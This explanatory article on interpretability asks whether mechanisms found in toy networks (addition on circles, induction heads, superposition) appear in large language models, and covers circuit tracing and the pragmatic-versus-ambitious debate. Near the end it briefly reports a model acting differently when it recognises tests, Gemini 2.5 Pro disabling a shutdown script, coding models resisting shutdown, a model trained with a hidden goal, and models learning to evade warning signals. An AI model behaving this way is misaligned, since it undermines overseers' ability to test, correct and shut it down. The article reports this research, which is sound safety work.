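The descriptions can still reveal details that are hard to see in a unit's overall activity. One unit in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its incoming weights respond to those verbs, but others lower its activity after "thought" or "believed", which might otherwise be confused with verbs of speech.

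### What separates a list from an explanation?

Researchers can now list every part of a small language model and give many of them plausible labels. But they have explained only the main paths from input to output, and only for a few predictions.

Part of the difference is that a label usually describes when a piece is used, while the model's output depends on how the pieces combine. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could calculate the output from their circuit diagrams without running the model. The diagrams show how strongly one part influenced another on a particular sentence, but they don't give a rule for calculating that influence on other sentences. Worm researchers were in a similar position in 2013 with most types of neuron.

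The many weak pieces account for much of the rest. Someone who knows the six main parts behind "her" can predict the word, but can't explain why its probability is 0.586 or say which change to the sentence would make the model choose another word. ARC derived the error rate of a network with ten weights from a description of its parts, but none of these studies did the same for a model's loss.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one weight at a time, so descriptions that each passed might still fail when combined. Replacing many pieces with their descriptions at once and running the model would be a more direct test.

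## Do mechanisms found in toy networks turn up in large language models?

Researchers can look for one mechanism in a large language model without a complete account of the model. If a toy network has shown them what to look for, they can search the larger model for it, interfere with it and measure how much of the behaviour changes. Three findings from toy networks make useful tests: an algorithm for addition, a type of attention head that continues repeated patterns, and superposition.

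### Adding 36 and 59

Nanda and colleagues' toy transformer added two numbers by combining their positions on circles. Language models might do ordinary addition the same way, although they aren't trained only to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this algorithm, called the Clock, in three openly available models with six to eight billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%.

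In GPT-J's activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because people write numbers in decimal, and a straight line along which the numbers increase. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they describe the model as storing numbers on a helix. Nine values give the position of a number *a*:

*a* itself, plus cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

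To add 36 and 59 on the circle with a period of 10, where neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, start with their angles, which are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The first circle separates 95 clearly from 94 and 96, and the second separates it from 85. Because 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, only the line separates them.

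To test whether GPT-J uses these values, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a sum, ran it again with a different first number, and replaced that number's activations with the helix's approximation of the activations for the original number. In the layer where this worked best, it raised the original answer's score by 7.21 on average. Inserting the real activations raised it by 8.34, so the nine values accounted for about 86% of the effect. Nine values chosen by a standard statistical method that doesn't look for circles raised it by only 6.13.

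The helix did nearly as well for subtraction. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered only about two-thirds of the effect, less than the statistical method did. GPT-J must therefore represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 provide 83.9% of the heads' combined effect. The researchers also took the most important 1% of the MLP units and replaced their inputs with combinations of waves with the four periods. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

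Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLP layers build the helix for the sum. They suspect that the layers multiply sines and cosines, but they did not isolate that step, and Nanda and colleagues had not explained it in the toy network either. The helix for the sum also accounted for less of the behaviour in Llama, the best of the models at addition, so the evidence is weakest there.

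### One algorithm or many rules?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than a single algorithm.

Using activation patching, Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit in Llama3-8B that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations. The circuit needed only about 200 units in each of the later MLP layers. The researchers plotted which problems activate each unit. One unit activates for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's size or to its remainder when divided by some other number. For 226 − 68, several units that follow such rules each raise the score of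 158 slightly, and together they raise it enough for the model to choose it. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to rules of this kind, although they counted a match even when the unit and the rule only partly agreed.

The researchers then disabled all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other problems. Disabling units from several rules that apply to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, as one would expect if the rules work together.

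The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A unit that is active for answers ending in 5 fits both a rule and a wave with a period of 10. A unit for answers between 150 and 180 fits the waves less well, because a unit following a wave with a period of 100 would also be active between 50 and 80 unless the line suppressed it. Choosing between the accounts would require a sum on which they predict different mistakes.

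Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to add by a mixture of the two. When the company's researchers traced how it adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimates the sum as about 92 and another that computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together, the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, which is harder to explain.

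Toy and large networks both need an intermediate step, such as looking up a pair of digits, because no single MLP unit can recognise a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. A unit adds a contribution from each number and is active if the total is positive. Suppose it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The four contributions then have a positive total. The unit gets the same four contributions from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of those, although neither makes 5.

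Language models therefore use circles for the last digit and combine several partial answers, much as the toy network does. But the frequencies of a toy network's circles depend on its random starting weights, while the periods in language models match the decimal system. Language models also have a path that estimates the size of the sum, which the toy network lacks because sums in modular addition wrap around and have no meaningful size.

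The learning process also seems to differ. The toy network first memorised its training examples. In Pythia, Nikankin and colleagues found that the rules developed gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, the earliest point they examined. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, though one could have formed and disappeared before then.

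A toy network that only adds also can't show how a model recognises that a text calls for addition. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its lookup for adding 6 and 9 when it predicts the year in an academic citation, where volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 should be from 1995. When the researchers swapped in the lookup for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Continuing a repeated pattern

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

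Suppose the tokens so far are 7, 3, 9, 7. A head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of 3 also carries the label "comes after 7". At the final 7, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that label and raises the score of 3 as the next token. A one-layer transformer can't do this, because all the heads in a layer work at the same time and the label has to be in place before another head can use it. To check that the heads hadn't merely learned which words tend to follow which, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions.

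In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, in transformers of any size. In larger models, the heads would match similar tokens as well as identical ones, so they could continue a pattern that doesn't repeat exactly. The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

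Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which most of the in-context learning appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture to alter when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLP layers, the evidence was mainly that the heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time, and the researchers warned that something else might explain this.

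Many people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot, cold; big, small; up", a model should continue with "down". Some attention heads produce a compact summary of such a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it do the task without any useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that several of the influential heads in GPT-J look like induction heads when the prompt contains examples, but do not behave like them on random repeated tokens.

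Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model find the right answer. For each kind, they selected the top 2% of heads.

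In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads, so earlier researchers who removed induction heads may also have removed some function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by removing heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They then tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

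| Heads removed | Accuracy on tasks learned from examples | Advantage of the 500th token over the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Falls about as little as after removing random heads, in models above one billion parameters | Shrinks more, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Falls much further, especially in larger models | Shrinks less |

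On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still matter more than function vector heads in the larger models, although the difference shrinks as the models get larger. Induction heads matter much less for learning a task from examples. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on task performance, so someone who studied only that model would have had little reason to distinguish them.

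The models contain induction heads at every size tested, with similar scores on repeated random tokens. So the mechanism found in the two-layer network also appears in these models, but it is not as important for learning from examples. Extending this trend to frontier models is risky because the largest of the 12 models, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, had unusually weak function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt do not know why.

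Induction heads may still help explain how models learn. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually stopped behaving like them, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. Removing induction heads during training would test this. If they are right, function vector heads should then develop late or not at all.

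### Storing more features than dimensions

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic built a toy network to study when superposition occurs. It receives a list *x* of feature values, compresses them into *m* numbers and tries to reconstruct the original list:

*y* = ReLU(*W* · *W*ᵀ · *x* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature. If there are more features than dimensions, the network can keep the *m* most common ones at right angles and ignore the rest, or it can store more of them in directions that overlap. The toy network favours overlap when each feature is rarely present and when the features are about equally common.

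In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of this network to explain a scaling law, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model gets bigger. They worked out how the loss should change as the width *m* increases, both with little superposition and with a lot.

If the network does not represent rare features, its loss depends on how common those features are. Suppose the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1. The loss is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*^(α − 1), so the scaling law depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank.

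If the network stores every feature, its loss comes mainly from the overlaps. When *n* directions of equal length share *m* dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two of them is at least

(*n* − *m*) / (*m* · (*n* − 1)),

which is close to 1/*m* when *n* is much larger than *m*. Fitting 50,000 tokens into 1,000 dimensions, for example, gives a minimum of 0.00098, and 2,000 dimensions give 0.00048. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss that comes from overlaps. In the toy networks this held for many different mixes of features, as long as α was no higher than about 1.5.

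Language is a good test of the difference because token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α close to 1. A model that ignored rare tokens would gain very little from extra width. If a model instead overlapped the representations of all tokens, its loss should be proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width, plus a constant that width cannot reduce.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the directions for different output tokens shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size was proportional to 1/*m*^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the exponent. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. At an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width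 leaves 53% of this part of the loss, compared with 50% in the toy network's prediction.

These measurements are good evidence that token representations overlap in language models, but weaker evidence that the overlap causes the scaling law. In the toy network, Liu and colleagues could increase or reduce superposition by changing how training adjusts the size of the weights. They did not do this in a language model, so this case lacks the kind of intervention that supports the other two. Wider models also usually have more layers, which must account for some of the improvement. The researchers argue that the parts of the loss due to limited width and limited depth probably shrink at a similar rate, but they haven't measured them separately. In at least one other theory, the loss is also proportional to 1/*m*, because a wider network can average out errors across more units doing the same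 job.

The test also treats tokens as the features. Researchers can count tokens, but they have no list of the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. Without such a list, it is hard to check the prediction, based on the 2022 network, about which features a model will overlap.

One condition from the toy network doesn't seem to apply to language models. Liu and colleagues got strong superposition in their main experiments by using a training rule that stops weights from shrinking, but language models reach it without such a rule. The researchers don't know why, but suspect the different loss function used to train language models is involved. They did not study how the loss falls with more data or longer training. They expect width to matter less above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers, and suggest that encouraging superposition could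 make a small model as good as a larger one, but these predictions are untested. Training two otherwise identical language models with different amounts of superposition would test both the suggestion about small models and the explanation of the scaling law.

### What independently trained models have in common

In each of these cases, researchers took a mechanism from a toy network and looked for it in larger models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) instead looked for what separately trained models share when they do the same task. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions in a model's activations that the task depends on.

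The method first measures how much activations vary along each direction across many inputs, and how sensitive the model's answer is to that direction. It keeps only the directions that score highly on both. Schiffman then tests these directions, the core, by ablation. The core is sufficient if the model can still do the task with only those directions, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to about chance.

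The first test of the method used three toy transformers that had learned to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models' weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a core that used three of its 64 dimensions. These cores lay in almost completely different directions but carried nearly the same information, and each core's changes from one symbol to the next matched the rule behind the sequence.

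For modular addition, the method found rotations without being set up to look for circles, which supports the Clock. It also showed that the number of frequencies depends on how long training lasts. As Schiffman kept training the networks with a penalty on large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached 26, the maximum for that task. Researchers who stopped training at different times could therefore correctly report different numbers of frequencies.

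Schiffman then applied the method to six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. The task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, and in every model a single direction in a late layer was enough to do it. The score is the probability that the model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance.

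| Change to the model | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the core direction | 0.91 or higher |
| Remove the core direction | 0.25 or lower |
| Reverse the core direction | 0.10 or lower |

After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction in one model cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman adjusted the direction while the models wrote longer texts, all six made agreement errors, including with verbs not used to find the direction. Sentences also had similar positions along this direction in different models, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between model families.

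A harder task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Other researchers had traced a circuit of 26 attention heads for this in the smallest GPT-2, but Schiffman notes that such methods had not extended to larger models. A core at the last word could control the answer in all six models, but removing it left the behaviour mostly intact. Removing it together with a second core, at the repeated name, brought performance close to chance. The two cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model.

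Schiffman also fitted a simple linear rule for how the core at the repeated name affects the core at the last word. When Schiffman altered the core at the repeated name, a rule fitted to the same model explained 77% of the change at the last word, and a rule fitted to another model explained 60% after the two models' activations were matched up. This is unusually direct evidence that a finding about one language model can help predict what happens inside another.

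This result does not yet show that a toy network's algorithm carries over to large language models. The cores from the toy transformers belong to different tasks, and nobody looked for them in the language models. Both language tasks also have two possible answers, and any model that can choose between singular and plural must represent them differently. The shared direction shows where the models keep the result but reveals little about how they found the subject of the sentence. Schiffman acknowledges that a researcher has to pose a precise question before the method can find a core, which limits its use for behaviour nobody has thought to ask about.

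### What carried over in the three cases

| | What transferred | What changed | What the toy network could not have revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Circles for numbers, and partial answers that combine | The periods match the decimal system, and a separate path estimates size | How a model recognises that a text calls for addition |
| Induction heads | The heads, in models of up to seven billion parameters | They matter little for learning tasks from examples in models above one billion parameters | Function vector heads, which develop later in training |
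| Superposition | Overlaps, and the loss that depends on size, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/width | Strong superposition arises without a special training rule | How much of the improvement comes from extra layers |

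## Why not study the large model directly?

Researchers looked for circles, induction heads and overlapping features in language models because they had already found them in toy networks. They could instead start with the model they want to understand, which would avoid the risk that a mechanism changes with size. Some behaviour doesn't occur in toy networks, so they may have to study it in the larger model.

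### A task that a toy network failed to learn

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave language models examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The prompt ends with a new sum, such as 3 + 3, and a model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, followed the pattern at least some of the time and improved with more examples. Llama 3 and Phi-4 almost always followed it when given eight examples.

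They also trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on prompts with five examples each.

| Sums in the training data | Ordinary sums correct | "One too high" correct | "Two too high" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Half ordinary, half one too high | 53.7% | 42.3% | 1.7% |
| Half ordinary, half two too high | 16.0% | 75.7% | 10.6% |

In the second row, the toy network scored about as well as it would if it could add but selected one of its two tasks at random. In the third, most of its answers were one too high, and such answers were never correct in its training data.

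Adding layers and changing the data mix did not help. Ye and colleagues suspect that the toy network needs different data or a better order of training, so the language models may have this ability because of their broad training rather than their size. They also mention another group that trained two-layer transformers on other tasks that can't be solved by copying and found a pair of connected heads like those in the language models. A small network may therefore be able to implement the mechanism, even though this one never learned it.

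Ye and colleagues used a form of activation patching on Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, to find the parts that moved the answer from 7 back towards 6 when their values were replaced with those from ordinary sums. They think the model's earlier layers compute the ordinary sum, so the model is about to predict 2 when it reaches the 3 in 1 + 1 = 3. Some heads register the mismatch. At the end of the prompt, other heads attend to the earlier answers, pick up this information and add 1 to the new sum.

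This works like an induction head, except that it copies an operation instead of a token. Ye and colleagues formed their hypothesis after noticing the resemblance. Research on toy networks therefore helped explain a behaviour that their own toy network could not learn.

### Parts that share the work or cover for each other

Six heads in Gemma 2 supply the extra 1 in parallel. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all six with outputs from ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The heads add 1 only in combination. One of the six raises the score of the number just above the ordinary sum, another raises the scores of all larger digits, and weaker heads outside the six lower the score of the ordinary sum or of the number below it.

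The same six heads help Gemma 2 shift letters in a simple cipher and add in base 8. The model is bad at base-8 addition. In 100 sums where both digits of the base-10 answer needed correcting, it corrected both in only 16.

The whole circuit has 18 heads and recovers 78% of the effect. Adding six more heads raised this to 89%, but two of those six did not fit the explanation. Four heads in the last two layers also work against the extra 1 on balance, and Ye and colleagues don't fully understand why.

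Backup parts make such experiments harder to interpret. Suppose one head adds 5 to the right answer's score, and a second head adds nothing while the first is working but adds 4 when the first is removed. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, so an experimenter would conclude that it hardly matters. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2025) lists this effect, known as self-repair, among the reasons a complete account of a large model still seems far out of reach.

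In Schiffman's test with Mary and John, the models mostly kept working after losing one core but not after losing two. That may be self-repair, but the experiment did not show whether the second core does anything new when the first is missing. Toy networks can also have redundant parts, such as the 85 working circuits in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

### From Chinchilla to circuit tracing

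In 2023, DeepMind researchers looked for the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that answer multiple-choice questions. After months of intensive work, they found a group of units that seemed to be involved, according to Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The units did less well when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott, critics of the field, present the study as a warning about how much work such a partial answer takes.

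In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a more general method for tracing how a model arrives at one prediction. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It resembles Turner, Wu and Batson's transcoder, but each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains researchers have to follow, because one feature can replace a series of near-copies in successive layers.

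In an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. The researchers therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features got wrong, and fix the attention proportions at their values in the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output for that prompt.

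With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of *s* on *t* = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*, *t*),

where *a*(*s*) is how active feature *s* is and *w*(*s*, *t*) is the virtual weight from *s* to *t*. If *s* has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 1 to the input of *t*. Adding up the effects from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes gives the whole input to *t*. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program then removes the least influential nodes, typically cutting their number to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

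Finally, a researcher labels the remaining features, groups similar ones and tests the resulting explanation on the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model predicted "Sacramento". Alongside these two steps, the model also uses a shortcut that doesn't depend on working out the state.

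They also found that the model can choose a rhyme before it starts writing the line. No toy network had led them to expect this, and they had thought the model would choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. Changing the planned word there changed how the next line ended, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

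### What circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they don't explain attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that this prediction depends on the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of attention in a two-layer network by identifying induction heads. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a step backwards in this respect.

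The same gap appears with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly picks option B as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but could only guess how attention uses them.

Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When a request for malicious code was written with scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes the graph showed on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although some answers depend on certain features being inactive. For example, the model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

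The tests on the original model guard against some of these errors. In one check, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when the researchers altered a feature in both the substitute and the original, the results diverged more with each layer. A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's immediate effects than for a long chain of effects.

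Other researchers can now check the method on different models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for openly available models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

### Fixing a problem with partial understanding

Sometimes researchers can use a model's activations without tracing a circuit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate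 of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad conduct instead of revealing it. Nanda's team doubts this but thinks it is important to check. If the team is right, a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to repair a safety test.

Nanda led the study of the toy transformer that adds on a circle, and his team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete explanations of networks. The team now picks a measurable problem in a current model that resembles one it expects in future models, and tries the simplest methods first. Its best argument for the change is its experience with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. The team spent much of 2024 making them more accurate, but the accuracy scores did not show whether the features were useful.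 Practical tests were more informative. For example, they showed that the team had been mostly wrong to predict that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

The simplest method may be to read the model's written reasoning and test changes to its prompt, without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read its reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Another group later found that some coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

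### The case for complete explanations

That exception illustrates the best argument on the other side. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks knowledge of mechanisms is more likely to remain useful than a collection of fixes.

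Gao also disputes that ambitious research lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and check whether the model still works. Every current method scores zero on the most demanding tests of this kind, so there is room to improve. Gao points out that the 2022 circuit for choosing between Mary and John used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units.

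However, the smaller circuits come from weight-sparse transformers rather than from an existing model. Leo Gao concedes that this method can't scale to frontier models by itself. He hopes that fully explaining a model like GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to build an explainable GPT-2 and then larger models, but nobody has completed the first step yet.

One reader replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible, because a language model contains too much detail about the world for a person to hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. ARC faces this difficulty with the 11 unexplained units of its 432-weight network. The reader added that if Gao accepted approximate answers, the ambitious programme would start to resemble the pragmatic one.

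Another reader defended Gao's position by arguing that when developers use a simpler method, such as training a model not to trigger a warning signal, the model may learn to avoid the signal while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. A fuller explanation of the behaviour might help developers correct its cause, and might be harder to evade.

ARC also wants full understanding, but argues that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers explaining AlgZoo's tiny networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model. It isn't strictly a prerequisite, because a language model might do the same task in a way that is easier to explain, but difficulty explaining the tiny networks is still a bad sign.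 The argument applies less to Nanda's team, which no longer aims for full explanations.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers shouldn't look for mechanisms in either large or small networks. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. They think it will omit unusual cases in particular, where the risks often lie.

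They also argue that if a short explanation could capture a model's behaviour, the model could probably be much smaller. The toy network for modular addition is a counterexample, since it has thousands of weights but a short formula predicts its answers. But modular addition has a short rule, and nobody has found one for language.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many units and strengthen or suppress the ones associated with traits such as honesty. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual components reveal little. Working with patterns has practical uses, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows. But a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, so their objection about unusual cases also applies to it.

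They describe the returns from more than a decade of mechanistic research as roughly nonexistent. Nanda's team sees real but partial progress, including the discovery that a model plans ahead when writing poems. The two sides disagree less about what a model contains. The team's working assumption is that a model has some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and it admits that researchers have made little progress on the rules.

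### Toy networks as test equipment

Toy networks could be worth studying even if none of their mechanisms appeared in a larger model. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* argues that neuroscientists should try new methods first on networks they already understand, because otherwise they can't tell whether the results are right. In one example, researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. They proposed silencing combinations of them instead, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

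A failure on a toy network is more informative than a success. If a method gives the wrong answer about a few neurons, there is little reason to expect it to do better on billions. But a method that passes might still fail on something that appears only in larger networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to whole objects in deep vision networks, an example The Transmitter gives.

Researchers can also create known answers in large models. In one exercise that Nanda's team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. This tests a method on a model of realistic size, but the researchers knew only which goal they had trained in, not how the model's weights produced the behaviour. In a toy network, researchers can check the mechanism as well.

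Toy networks also help researchers work out what should count as an explanation. In the dispute over shuffles, for example, researchers could devise better tests because the network was small enough to examine unit by unit, which would have been much harder in a language model. ARC thinks slightly complex models have been neglected partly because of confusion about what should count as an explanation.

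### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Researchers can test whether explaining one small model makes the next one easier to explain. If Gao's team explains a model like GPT-1, it can measure whether the lessons reduce the work needed for GPT-2. Researchers can also check whether a fix like the one for Sonnet 4.5 keeps working on later models, and whether methods that passed tests on toy networks find more hidden goals than methods never tested that way. To test the claim that short explanations miss unusual cases, they can check an explanation's predictions on deliberately unusual inputs.

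Other disagreements are about what the research is for. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match all human abilities within two to five years. When that will happen is a factual question, but how much to sacrifice for an early result is a matter of priorities. An explanation that covers the main cases is enough for someone who wants to make a current model somewhat safer, but not for someone who wants assurance about a one-in-a-million failure.

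The choice is also less stark than the titles *Pragmatic Vision* and *Ambitious Vision* suggest. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme, even though it gives up some rigour to work on larger models. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and its claim is about what the next researcher to enter the field should do. Hendrycks and Hiscott, by contrast, want to reduce the resources going to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

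## What evidence would justify carrying a finding from a small model to a large one?

Biologists faced this question long before AI researchers did. They feed chemicals to rats to find out what causes cancer in people, and breed flies to learn about genes in general. A model organism is a species that biologists study partly to learn about others. According to an influential account by Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), a model organism has a scope, the range of species it stands for, and a target, the features it should share with them.

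Claims about toy networks are often vague about which models they cover and how much of the mechanism they describe. "Transformers add numbers on a circle" could apply to all transformers or only to those trained solely on addition. It could also describe just the circular representation of numbers or every step of the calculation.

### The extrapolator's circle

In the 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel called the main difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Biologists test a chemical on rats because they can't test it on people. To know that rats are a good substitute, they seem to need to know how the chemical works in people, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. Trott explains the circle in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book.

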